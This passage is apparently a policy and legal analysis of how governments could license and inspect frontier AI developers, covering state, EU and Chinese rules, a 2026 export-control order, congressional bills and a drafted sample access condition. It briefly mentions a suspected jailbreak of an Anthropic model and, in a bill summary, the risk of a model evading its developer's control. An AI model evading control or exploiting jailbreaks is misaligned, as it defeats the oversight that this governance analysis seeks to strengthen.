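SB 53 could, however, make a voluntary arrangement harder to abandon. A large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own published framework. If the framework promises outside evaluators continuous access, the developer can't lawfully end that access without changing the framework. It would then have to publish the new version and justify any material change within 30 days. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California carries out the Act will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

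New York's RAISE Act, which also lacks a duty to admit inspectors, will shorten the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits begin in 2028. They will give outside auditors periodic access to developers, but not the continuous presence of a resident inspector.

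The European Union has stronger powers. Under Article 91 of its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and information from companies that provide general-purpose models in the EU. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model when those documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or when it needs to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. It can appoint outside experts and request access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It must give reasons for the request and set a deadline.

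A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or withdraw it from the market. These powers are the closest Western equivalent to a right of inspection backed by a serious penalty.

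Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act don't provide for officials to work at the company. EU product law lets market surveillance authorities enter business premises, and the AI Act gives the Commission's AI Office such powers over products that a developer builds on its own model. The AI Office might be able to use these powers to inspect a chatbot's developer, but it is less clear whether it could use them to watch the training of a model not yet on sale. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, says developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. The EU's code of practice for these companies calls for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term.

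China comes closer to combining permission to operate with inspection. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company whose public generative AI service could influence opinion or mobilize people must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, regulators must accept the filing before a public launch, so it works much like a license. Article 19 requires companies to cooperate with inspections, explain the sources, size and types of their training data, how they label it and how their algorithms work, and give inspectors technical help. Inspectors must keep trade secrets confidential.

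The Chinese rules don't require resident inspectors, and they exempt models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in mainland China. They also mainly address the content a service provides to users, including political content that the state prohibits. A regulator worried about a dangerous model in a laboratory would need rules that don't depend on a public release.

### The export-control order of June 2026

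On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order stating that it created no licensing requirement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter restricting access to two of its AI models. The letter, quoted by RUSI, directed the company to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national". Anthropic had launched Fable 5 on June 9. The ban applied inside the United States as well as abroad and included Anthropic's own foreign employees.

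The letter could apply to people in San Francisco because US export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even if nothing crosses a border. Anthropic suspended access for all customers because complying customer by customer would have been difficult.

The government cited concerns over emerging technologies "essential to the national security of the United States". It also disagreed with Anthropic about a suspected *jailbreak*, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, that adversaries might exploit. The concern had a serious basis, since Anthropic itself had announced in April that Mythos had unusually strong hacking abilities. But the company was also in a lawsuit with the administration, which had designated it a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of its models, so critics had reason to wonder whether the suspected jailbreak was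 the government's only reason.

On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch but limited it at the government's request. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amounted to licensing without explicit authority from Congress. Officials decided when companies could release models and who could have them first, under unpublished standards. The think tank, which is critical of Trump, warns that a president could use this system to favor one developer or give his own party early access to a model before an election. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been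 legitimate, and that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. It wants Congress to write the missing rules, including public disclosure and court review.

The critics are right that OpenAI was under pressure to ask before releasing GPT-5.6. No law required it to, but it had just seen what happened to a competitor. The defense is that officials faced an urgent risk with no statute written for it, and export law was available. That may justify a short emergency order, but not keeping the standards secret once the emergency has passed. RUSI contrasts the American approach with the EU's, where the law at least states publicly when the Commission may demand access.

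Calling the system a license is also misleading because an unwritten approval process, unlike the NRC's rules, cannot contain a formal duty to grant access. Officials could privately tell a developer that its next model will be released sooner if it admits inspectors, but no rule would define which records the inspectors could read or how the company could object. A court applying *Burger* would look for those limits in a statute and find none.

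The power to suspend the models also didn't put anyone inside Anthropic. Export law lets the Commerce Department demand certain records, but Lutnick's directive only restricted who could use two models, and Anthropic's American employees could keep using both. It didn't provide for officials to watch the company's safety tests, question its engineers or see what it was training next. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and after the G7 summit in mid-June they were reportedly working on a way to assess the severity of such flaws. An inspector already at the company could have followed its testing before the launch, when a fault would have been easier to fix.

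## What frontier AI licensing proposals say about inspection

Neither of the two strongest AI bills drafted in Congress by December 2026 combines a license with government inspectors. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, but would leave inspection to private organizations. The draft SAFE AI Act would embed government evaluators inside developers, but would back them with fines and emergency orders instead of a license. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares both with a third bill, the revised FRONTIER Act.

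### Proposals from 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, Markus Anderljung and colleagues suggested licensing as one way to make frontier AI developers follow safety standards. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a short framework for a law under which an independent body would license developers of models such as GPT-4 and could audit any company that applied. The framework tied inspection to licensing, as reactor law does, but didn't define which records the auditors could read.

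In a 2024 paper, Jonas Schuett and colleagues argued that it was too early for detailed rules because the technology was changing quickly. They preferred to start with broad principles and close supervision, and suggested that regulators could base staff in developers' offices. In another paper that year, Cole Salvador proposed that the largest projects should need approval before training and again before deployment. The first approval would involve the regulator before the company had anything to sell.

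In December 2024 Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced S. 5616, which would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review the most powerful models before deployment. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended about two weeks later.

### The main proposals compared

| Proposal | What needs permission | Who inspects | What they may see | What follows refusal | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
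| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | Nothing, but only developers that take part in testing may deploy | Department of Energy | Code, training data and model weights, on request | A ban on deployment and at least $1 million a day | Taxpayers |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | Nothing, but large developers must register | Private organizations that the Commerce Department licenses | Unredacted records, staff and systems, on request | Up to $1 million a day and a possible court order | The developer |
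| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Nothing, but models must meet government standards | Government evaluators inside the company | Models, before internal or external use | Civil penalties | The government employs the evaluators |
| MONITOR Act | Releasing an advanced model | Private verification organizations | Advanced models | Presumably no approval | Not in the account by Hashim and colleagues |
| Anthropic's draft | Nothing | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | The developer and its models, periodically | The government may block a model only for an imminent and very large risk | The developer may |

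The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, most closely resembles the drug law that bans sales from a factory that obstructs inspectors. A developer that withheld its code or *model weights*, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, could not legally deploy the model, though the government wouldn't judge whether the model was safe enough to sell. The bill's penalty is at least $1 million a day, whereas the FRONTIER Act's is at most $1 million a day.

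This sanction, like the drug law's ban on sales, wouldn't deter a developer that uses its model only internally; only the daily fine would. The bill also provides for testing by request but not for government staff to work at the company.

### The FRONTIER Act licenses the inspectors

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored H.R. 9925, which he and Representative Scott Franklin announced on July 23, 2026. The bill had five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

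The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, imposes greater duties on larger developers. It defines a "large" frontier developer as one that has had more than $50 million in revenue over the past three years and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion.

Under the bill, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. This is a registration rather than a license, because the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and officials have no ground for rejecting an accurate one. A developer that turned inspectors away would stay registered as long as it kept the statement current and paid the fee. Operating without registration would cost $10,000 a day, or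 $3.65 million a year. The fee can cover only the cost of registration, so it couldn't pay for inspectors.

Under this bill, only the inspectors need a license. Every very large developer must hire an *independent verification organization* (IVO), a private assessor that the Commerce Department licenses to check developers' safety practices. The IVO must assess the models a developer uses internally as well as those it releases, which fills a gap left by product approval.

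The access clause entitles the IVO to "timely access upon request" to unredacted materials, records, personnel and systems. Unlike the NRC's reactor rule, it covers staff and records in the same clause, but it is otherwise weaker. The IVO has to ask for access, and the developer can dispute what is timely or "reasonably necessary" for the assessment. The clause gives the IVO a broad right to information but doesn't mention premises, so an IVO that wanted a permanent desk on site would have to negotiate for one.

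Government officials would learn about the developer mainly through the IVO. They could read its unredacted reports and the supporting material, and order an extra assessment at any time, but they would have no right to enter the developer's premises. The IVO would have to report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so that the developer can't ask for changes before officials read it.

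The developer chooses its IVO and could look for a lenient one, much as Countrywide looked for a gentler bank supervisor. This could encourage IVOs to compete by being lenient. The bill partly counters this by requiring the Commerce Department to revoke an IVO's license if models it verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This gives IVOs a reason to report problems in writing. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because the bill protects IVOs from liability for catastrophes except in cases of willful misconduct. A drafter could remove the incentive to be lenient more directly by letting the regulator assign IVOs and collect their fees.

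### What happens if a developer refuses an IVO

Refusing access could cost a very large developer up to $1 million per violation per day. The Attorney General would have to sue to collect the penalty, and could ask the court to order compliance. State attorneys general who had opted in to receive the IVOs' reports could sue too.

The bill's strongest power, separate from the access clause, is the Commerce Secretary's authority to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means, roughly, a present or impending risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. A provisional order could take effect at once and last up to 45 days. A final order could last 90 days and be renewed. Violating either order could bring a penalty of $10 million a day, about 5 percent of Anthropic's daily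 revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A willful violation could also bring up to ten years in prison.

Shutting out an IVO isn't in itself a reason for such an order. The Secretary would first have to decide the model was dangerous, and the best evidence might be in the records the developer was withholding. The FDIC had the same problem at Washington Mutual, where it had to show the bank was in trouble before it could send more examiners to investigate. A drafter could fix this by allowing a short suspension for refusing access, which would end as soon as the developer complied.

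Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has since released a revised version. It keeps the IVOs and the power to block dangerous models, but Hashim and colleagues describe it as the least prescriptive of the three bills, with no binding federal safety standards. Trahan is still talking to Obernolte, who hasn't formally joined the new version.

The largest change for state legislators is that the revised version leaves stronger state laws in place. The July text would have barred states from trying to reduce catastrophic risk by requiring developers to obtain approval, undergo audits or give assessors access to models, so a state could not have licensed developers on condition that they admit inspectors.

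### Government evaluators under the SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19, 2026, and a discussion draft followed about two weeks later. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs called the act "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws. Maloy is a Republican, which makes SAFE the only one of the three proposals with formal support from both parties.

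Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Under the July FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the government would depend on a private IVO for most of its information.

Embedded evaluators would also suit the draft's limits on AI development. SAFE would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, limit how quickly a developer's models gain capabilities or the resources it puts into developing them. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. An outside tester can measure a finished model's capabilities but can't easily tell how much computing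 power went into it or whether people directed the research, so someone has to follow the work as it happens.

Under the draft, a developer that kept the evaluators out would face civil penalties. Because their access isn't a condition of permission to operate, the size of those penalties matters more than it would under a license. The government could use the emergency power against a developer only if it believed that a model posed a serious and immediate danger.

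Hashim and colleagues rate SAFE the strongest of the three but see its timing as its biggest problem. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, while most other measures would take effect after 18 months. Evaluators could use that time to learn how the companies work, as the NRC's inspectors did at the uranium enrichment plants.

### Approval before release under the MONITOR Act

In September 2026, Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" were among the most promising ideas, and that a law should require them at every company. He introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026.

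Hashim and colleagues call MONITOR "a full-on licensing regime", but it is more precisely product approval, because a developer needs permission to release each model, not to be in the business. A developer that obstructed inspectors would presumably be unable to release its next model but still be able to sell those already approved. It could also keep using an unreleased model internally, unless another part of the law prohibited this.

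Product approval has a practical advantage over a long license because it would bring developers back to the regulator more often. A reactor owner may hold the same license for 40 years, whereas a developer that releases several models a year would need approval for each one. The regulator could use these reviews to settle disputes over access before they became serious enough to justify closure. The statute should therefore let the regulator refuse a new model because of a developer's past obstruction, an explicit power that FDA lacked with Sun Pharma.

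### A ban, a company's draft and California's bills

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go beyond licensing. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Enforcing a ban also takes inspectors, but license conditions alone can't give them access, since nobody can hold a license for something illegal. Inspectors looking for secret projects would need warrants or some other legal authority, as they do under the law on chemical weapons.

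Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a more limited bill, circulated by Anthropic, that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The July FRONTIER Act uses the same figures but covers more dangers, including chemical and nuclear weapons and some crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

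Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess developers periodically. Developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. This deadline is reasonable for a periodic audit but slow if the evaluator discovers the danger early in a long one.

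Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. Anthropic's spokesperson defended the proposals as "sensible policies". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company said it would revise the draft after criticism from safety advocates.

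California may act before Congress does. On December 8, PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reported that state lawmakers want independent auditors stationed inside the companies that build the most advanced models. The auditors would be private rather than state employees, but the law would require companies to admit them, so their access wouldn't depend on a company's continued goodwill, as Anthropic's arrangement with METR does.

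In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed two California bills introduced the day before. AB 1, the ASSURE Act, coauthored by the Assembly speaker, would strengthen SB 53, the state's existing transparency law. SB 27 would limit the share of computing power that developers devote to AI research, set minimum spending on safety and delay the use of new models in that research. Mowshowitz endorsed both, but wrote that a year earlier he would not have endorsed a bill like SB 27 because he would have feared that the state would carry it out poorly or too aggressively. Enforcing SB 27 would require detailed knowledge of how a company uses its computers, so continuous access would be more useful than an annual audit.

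None of the federal proposals is close to becoming law. As of September, Congress had no timetable for votes on Sanders's ban or Hawley's safety bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Other senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models but would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

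### The case for a license

The main argument for licensing is that it shifts the burden of proof from the government to the developer. Under the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, the government has to show that a model is dangerous, mostly from evidence that the developer holds. A license applicant instead has to show that it meets the license's conditions. If one condition is giving inspectors access, a developer that refuses them fails it whether or not anyone can prove that its model is dangerous.

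A license can also cover training and internal use. Requiring approval only before release would miss models that a developer never intends to sell, and this gap matters more as developers use their best models for their own research.

An early license could consist mostly of duties that a regulator can check long before it can set a safety standard for models, such as admitting inspectors, keeping records and following the company's own safety procedures. The inspectors' experience would help the regulator write technical standards later. Critics can reasonably reply that nobody yet knows how to define a safe frontier model, so a license might give the public false confidence. That is a good reason to keep detailed technical standards out of the statute, but a weaker reason to have no license at all.

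### Would licensing protect the largest developers?

A license costs money to obtain and keep, and a company with thousands of employees can absorb that cost more easily than a startup. Large developers also have more opportunity to influence a license's conditions. Licensing could favor existing AI companies as it favored existing airlines under the 1938 airline law, which gave them certificates almost automatically but required new carriers to prove that the public needed their service.

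The usual reply is to exempt small firms. The July FRONTIER Act requires an IVO only at companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years. Officials may raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, which protects smaller firms from a regulator that wants to expand. It also means that if training becomes much cheaper, a small developer could build a dangerous model without having to hire an IVO.

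Thresholds don't help a challenger that has just crossed them. If approvals take months, an established developer can sell its previous model while it waits, but a new company may have nothing to sell. The regulator should therefore have a deadline for each decision, and the statute should bar it from considering whether the market needs another developer. With both provisions, licensing would probably still favor large firms somewhat, but far less than the airline certificates did.

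### Would licensing end open-weight release?

Some developers publish their model weights, so anyone can download the model, study it and run it on their own computers. The developer can't monitor those copies or take them back. A license that required developers to control every later use of a model would prevent them from publishing the weights, and independent researchers and small companies would lose models they depend on.

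An access condition lets inspectors examine the company that trains the model, not the people who download it. The regulator can test the model before release and allow its weights to be published if the result is satisfactory. The July FRONTIER Act doesn't ban weight releases, but it treats a release as a change that can require a new published report. Its computing threshold also excludes smaller open models.

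The objection is stronger for the most capable models. An emergency order can stop a developer from offering a model through its own service, but it can't delete copies that other people have downloaded. A cautious regulator would therefore demand more evidence before an open release than before a closed one, and for some models it might never be satisfied. SAFE's liability rules could add to the caution, because they would hold developers responsible for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Supporters of licensing should admit that it would prevent some open releases, though they can argue that mistakes in those releases would be the hardest to correct.

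A national license also can't stop a foreign developer from publishing model weights that Americans download, but inspecting the developers it covers can still be useful.

### Would politicians misuse approvals?

A government that can refuse a license can use that power to punish critics or help friends. AI developers have reason to worry about this, given how the government used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026, during a lawsuit between the two. A regulator with staff inside a company would also know more about its weaknesses.

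The best reply is that officials already influence releases, under rules that outsiders cannot read. Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. A statute can at least require published standards, written reasons and a prompt appeal.

The July FRONTIER Act shows what such limits might look like. Its emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to describe the danger in writing, notify Congress within three days and publish any final order, with limited redactions. At a hearing, the government would have to show the developer the information it relied on and prove its case.

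These limits leave some room for abuse. The Commerce Secretary is a member of the president's cabinet, appoints the official in charge of AI security, and can issue an order without that official's agreement. Apart from constitutional claims, a developer couldn't challenge a provisional order in court until a final order replaced it. An order lasting 45 days could seriously harm a company in the middle of a major release. A president would find it harder to direct an independent commission with members from both parties and fixed terms, but would still choose its members.

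Prior approval needs a further safeguard because an official can harm a developer by leaving an application undecided for months, whereas an emergency order requires the government to act and give reasons. MONITOR's sponsors could address this by letting a court order a decision once a deadline has passed. Automatic approval after the deadline would be quicker, but it would reward a developer for stalling its inspectors, so the countdown should pause whenever the developer withholds access.

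## Drafting and testing an access condition for frontier AI developers

A license for AI developers has to name the activity that becomes illegal without it, and that choice largely decides what inspectors can see.

| Licensed activity | What inspectors could follow | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training above a computing threshold | Large training runs | Capable models that fall below the threshold |
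| Internal use | How employees and AI agents use a new model | The training that came before |
| Release | The developer's final tests | Models the company keeps for itself |
| All three, at any company above a spending threshold | A model's whole history at that company | Dangerous models that smaller companies build cheaply |

Computing thresholds usually count the arithmetic operations used to train a model, with 10^26 as a common cutoff. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that this number is a poor guide to danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which gave better answers the longer it worked on a question, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model almost certainly fell below the cutoff, yet it could beat many leading models at math and coding.

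The operations are also hard to count. A regulator would have to decide whether to include failed training runs or the computing that produced synthetic training data, and a developer could plan its work to stay just under the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate companies according to features such as annual spending on AI research. They take no position on what the rules should require, but their approach suits an access condition because inspectors are stationed at a company rather than assigned to a single model.

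### A sample condition

The condition below is an original illustration, not the text of any bill. It assumes that Congress has created a federal regulator and expressly authorized it to inspect on these terms without a warrant. The spending threshold matches the one for "very large" developers in the July FRONTIER Act.

1. **License.** A developer that has spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past three years may not train, use internally or release a general-purpose AI model in the United States without a license. Nobody needs the regulator's approval to publish research, opinions or source code.
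2. **Workspace.** The licensee must give inspectors a private office at each main site where it does licensed work, and badges that open every door the head of safety can open. Employees and contractors may not warn anyone, at any site, that an inspector has arrived.
3. **System accounts.** The licensee must give inspectors read-only accounts that show its training schedule, computing use, safety tests, incident reports and logs of what its own AI agents do inside the company. Inspectors may not copy model weights.
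4. **Other records.** To see any other record of licensed work, including employees' messages and users' conversations, an inspector must make a written request that states the subject, the period and the reason. The licensee has two business days to comply, and must first remove users' names unless the request explains why they matter.
5. **Interviews.** Inspectors may question employees and contractors in private about licensed work. Anyone they question may bring a lawyer and may decline to give an incriminating answer. The licensee may not punish anyone for talking to an inspector.
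6. **Confidentiality.** The regulator may use what it learns only to oversee licensed work, though it may report evidence of a serious crime. It may not give trade secrets to competitors or to agencies that buy from the licensee. Its inspector general and the responsible committees of Congress may read everything in confidence.
7. **Limits on inspectors.** Inspectors must follow a written yearly plan that lists the sites, systems and subjects they will examine. A senior official must approve any departure in writing. Inspectors may not read legal advice, salary records or files on unrelated businesses.
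8. **Objections.** The licensee may take an objection to an administrative law judge within two business days. The judge may narrow or cancel the request and must rule within five more. The licensee must preserve the records in the meantime, and no penalty runs until the judge rules.
9. **Sanctions.** A licensee that still refuses must pay 5 percent of its average daily revenue for each day of the first week, 10 percent in the second, 20 percent in the third and 40 percent after that. From the third week it may not release a new model. After 30 days the regulator may suspend the license. If there is an immediate danger, it may suspend the work concerned at once, and a judge must hear the licensee within five days.
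10. **Existing developers.** A developer already at work on the qualifying date may continue if it applies within 120 days and admits inspectors from the day it applies. This permission lasts until the regulator decides, or for 18 months if that comes first.
11. **International inspectors (optional).** If a treaty provides for them, the regulator may bring in international inspectors by written notice, under the same limits. The licensee may cover trade secrets if it offers another way to answer the inspectors' questions.

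Under clause 9, a developer with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of about $185 million a day would owe about $9 million for the first day and $1.1 billion after 30 days. It might argue that this violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines. The government could reply that the fine starts low, follows a judge's ruling and stops when the developer complies.

### The yearly bill for five developers

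The NRC spends about $499,000 a year for each employee who does direct regulatory work, including support staff and overhead. About $228,000 of that is the employee's pay and benefits. An AI regulator would have to compete for staff with the companies it inspects, so the estimate below doubles pay and benefits, which raises the annual cost to about $727,000 for each such employee. This doubling is an assumption, as are the staffing levels and the equipment budget.

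| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors | 8 at each of 5 developers | $29.1 million |
| Specialists at headquarters | 20 | $14.5 million |
| Computing, secure equipment and outside experts | A fixed sum | $20 million |
| Total | | $63.6 million |

An equal share would be $12.7 million, less than two hours' revenue for Anthropic. If the regulator needed twice as many people, each share would rise to about $21 million, still less than three hours' revenue.

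To ease the burden on the smallest of the five developers, the regulator could divide half the cost equally and the other half in proportion to AI revenue. A developer with 40 percent of the group's AI revenue would then pay $19.1 million, and one with 5 percent would pay about $8 million. Congress would still have to fund the first year, since the regulator must hire inspectors before it has any licensees to charge.

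### Would AI count as closely regulated?

If a court put AI in the same category as liquor and mining, the government could defend clauses 2 and 3 under *Burger*. If not, inspectors would generally have to get the developer's consent, get a warrant or give the developer a chance to object first.

A developer would point out that the Supreme Court in *Patel* counted only four closely regulated industries in 45 years, and that AI has almost no history of inspection. Requiring a license wouldn't settle whether AI development is closely regulated. The Tenth Circuit (2024) considered a Kansas law that licenses people who house pet animals. The state can suspend or revoke the license of anyone who refuses an inspection, yet the judges sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether the business was closely regulated.

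According to the Animal Legal & Historical Center, the factors the court considered relevant include the history of warrantless inspections, how extensive the rules are, and whether other jurisdictions have similar ones. The first factor weighs against warrantless inspections of AI developers. On the second, the law firm Akerman observed that neither California's nor New York's law had a clear way to check whether developers follow their own safety plans. Illinois has added audits, but private auditors will conduct them.

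The government would answer that, under *Dewey*, a dangerous industry doesn't need a long history of regulation. Legislatures now write AI laws around the risk of mass death. A licensing statute would add detailed rules on testing and security, and these would be much closer to mine safety standards than to the hotel rules in *Patel*.

Some judges require less than that. In 2026 a federal judge in New York found that the city's for-hire car trade was closely regulated, citing the number of rules and the risks to the public, and upheld a rule requiring companies to hand over drop-off data for every ride. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of the company that appealed, objects that almost any modern industry would count as closely regulated on that reasoning.

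The government's argument is worth making, but a drafter shouldn't depend on it. A court would probably find it more convincing after several years of detailed safety rules than on the day the first license is issued. Until then, much of the condition's legal defense rests on clause 8, which gives developers the review before penalties that *Patel* requires for ordinary businesses. The resident's office and the standing accounts would still be open to challenge, because an inspector uses them without making a request that anyone could review.

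Developers could probably sue over the wording of the condition as soon as it took effect, but they might have to wait to challenge how inspectors use it. In a California gun-dealer case, the Ninth Circuit (2026) held that two dealers who worked from home lacked standing to object to searches that were still hypothetical.

### Logs and messages

Continuous access to a company's messages would be a much larger search than a factory visit. A factory inspector sees one area at a time, on the days of the visit. With an account on the company's message system, an inspector could search years of conversations among thousands of employees in a few seconds, including conversations unrelated to safety.

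In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a record of where someone's phone has been, even though the phone company holds the record. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* describes the decision as a limit on the older rule that people lose their privacy in information they share with a company. A chatbot user could make a similar argument about conversations stored by a developer, which can also reveal a lot about a person.

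The case closest to clause 4 is *Airbnb, Inc. v. City of N.Y.* (Southern District of New York, 2019). New York City had ordered home-rental platforms to submit a monthly report on every short-term rental, with the host's name, address and earnings, whether or not anyone suspected a violation. Judge Paul Engelmayer blocked the order before it took effect. He held that the demand was a search even though no official entered a building, and that the platforms had their own privacy interest in records about their customers. Airbnb had not given up that interest by complying with earlier subpoenas or by warning users that it might share their data.

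Engelmayer called the scale of the demand "breathtaking", since it would have covered more than 700,000 Airbnb bookings in 2016. The city had issued only 15 targeted subpoenas to the two platforms that sued, so there was little evidence that narrower requests had failed. The platforms also had no chance to contest a monthly demand before facing penalties. The ruling was preliminary and came from one trial judge, and the ride-data decision from the same court reached the opposite result. But a regulator that copied every message or user conversation at an AI company would face the same objections.

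A narrow stream of data is easier to defend, even if it is continuous. Maine requires lobster boats with federal permits to carry a tracker that records their position once a minute whenever they are in the water, including on personal trips. The First Circuit's *Thompson v. Wilson* (2025) upheld the rule, holding that the state had to show a need for warrantless searches but not that it had chosen the least intrusive kind. The judges stressed that the device records only time and position, and they did not apply *Carpenter* because it concerned evidence of crime. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on October 5, as ABC News' *Supreme Court declines to hear case of a lobster fisherman* (2026) reported.

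*Thompson* doesn't help the government show that AI is closely regulated, because the fisherman had conceded that lobstering was. The Supreme Court's refusal to hear the case also sets no national precedent, and the Fifth Circuit had set aside a similar tracking rule for charter boats. But the decision's distinction between the lobster tracker and Airbnb's database is useful to a drafter. A log of the computing used in each training run resembles the tracker, so clause 3 lets inspectors watch it continuously. Messages and user conversations resemble the database, so clause 4 requires a specific request.

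Access to the AI agents' logs is the weakest part of clause 3. The logs show whether a model is doing something dangerous inside the company, but they may also contain employees' instructions and confidential files. If a court objected, the regulator could use software to flag suspicious actions and require a written request for access to the full log.

Inspectors' discretion also needs limits. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Court rules cannabis inspections violated Fourth Amendment* reports that a court rejected one state inspection program because it left officers too much discretion. The foundation campaigns against such programs, but the yearly plan in clause 7 is an easy precaution against the same objection.

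### Licensing code and compelling disclosure

A license that controls what people may publish raises a First Amendment problem. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, the author of an encryption program called Snuffle, challenged export rules that required a license for such software. He argued that the rules stopped him from teaching or publishing his work.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, write that a district court agreed software could be speech. By their account, the Ninth Circuit protected Bernstein's program because he used it to share ideas with other researchers, but did not extend that protection to *object code*, which only gives instructions to a machine. They note that the case is not binding precedent. Two other appeals courts have since held that code can be both expressive and functional, which leaves the government some room to regulate what the code does.

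On this reasoning, Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not model weights, which nobody reads as an argument. Critics can reply that these models are made to produce language, so their function can't be separated from expression. The First Amendment probably does protect text that people write with a model, and a ban on releasing the model would prevent some of that text from being written.

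The legal risk depends on what the government wants to approve. A ban on publishing research is a classic *prior restraint*, which courts presume is unconstitutional unless publication poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Mark and Scher expect courts to be more tolerant of a licensing process for models with procedural safeguards. The sample condition should be safer than either, because clause 1 does not restrict papers or source code, and clause 9 lets the regulator stop a release because a developer shut out inspectors, without judging anything the model might write. The condition is most vulnerable to a challenge from a developer that publishes its weights and argues that publishing them is itself expression.

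Developers could also object to telling the government what they know. In two 2024 cases, the Ninth Circuit sided with companies against California disclosure laws. The law in *X Corp. v. Bonta* required large social media companies to report how they define and handle subjects such as hate speech. The law in *NetChoice v. Bonta* required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content. California would have kept those assessments confidential, so confidentiality alone may not overcome the objection.

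Both laws required companies to give opinions on disputed subjects. An inspector who reads existing safety tests, or asks an engineer when a training run began, is seeking facts about licensed work, as bank examiners do every day. The sample condition therefore doesn't require a developer to write about whether its model is good for society. The regulator could still require a technical risk assessment, but it should limit the questions to measurable dangers, such as a model's ability to help make a weapon.

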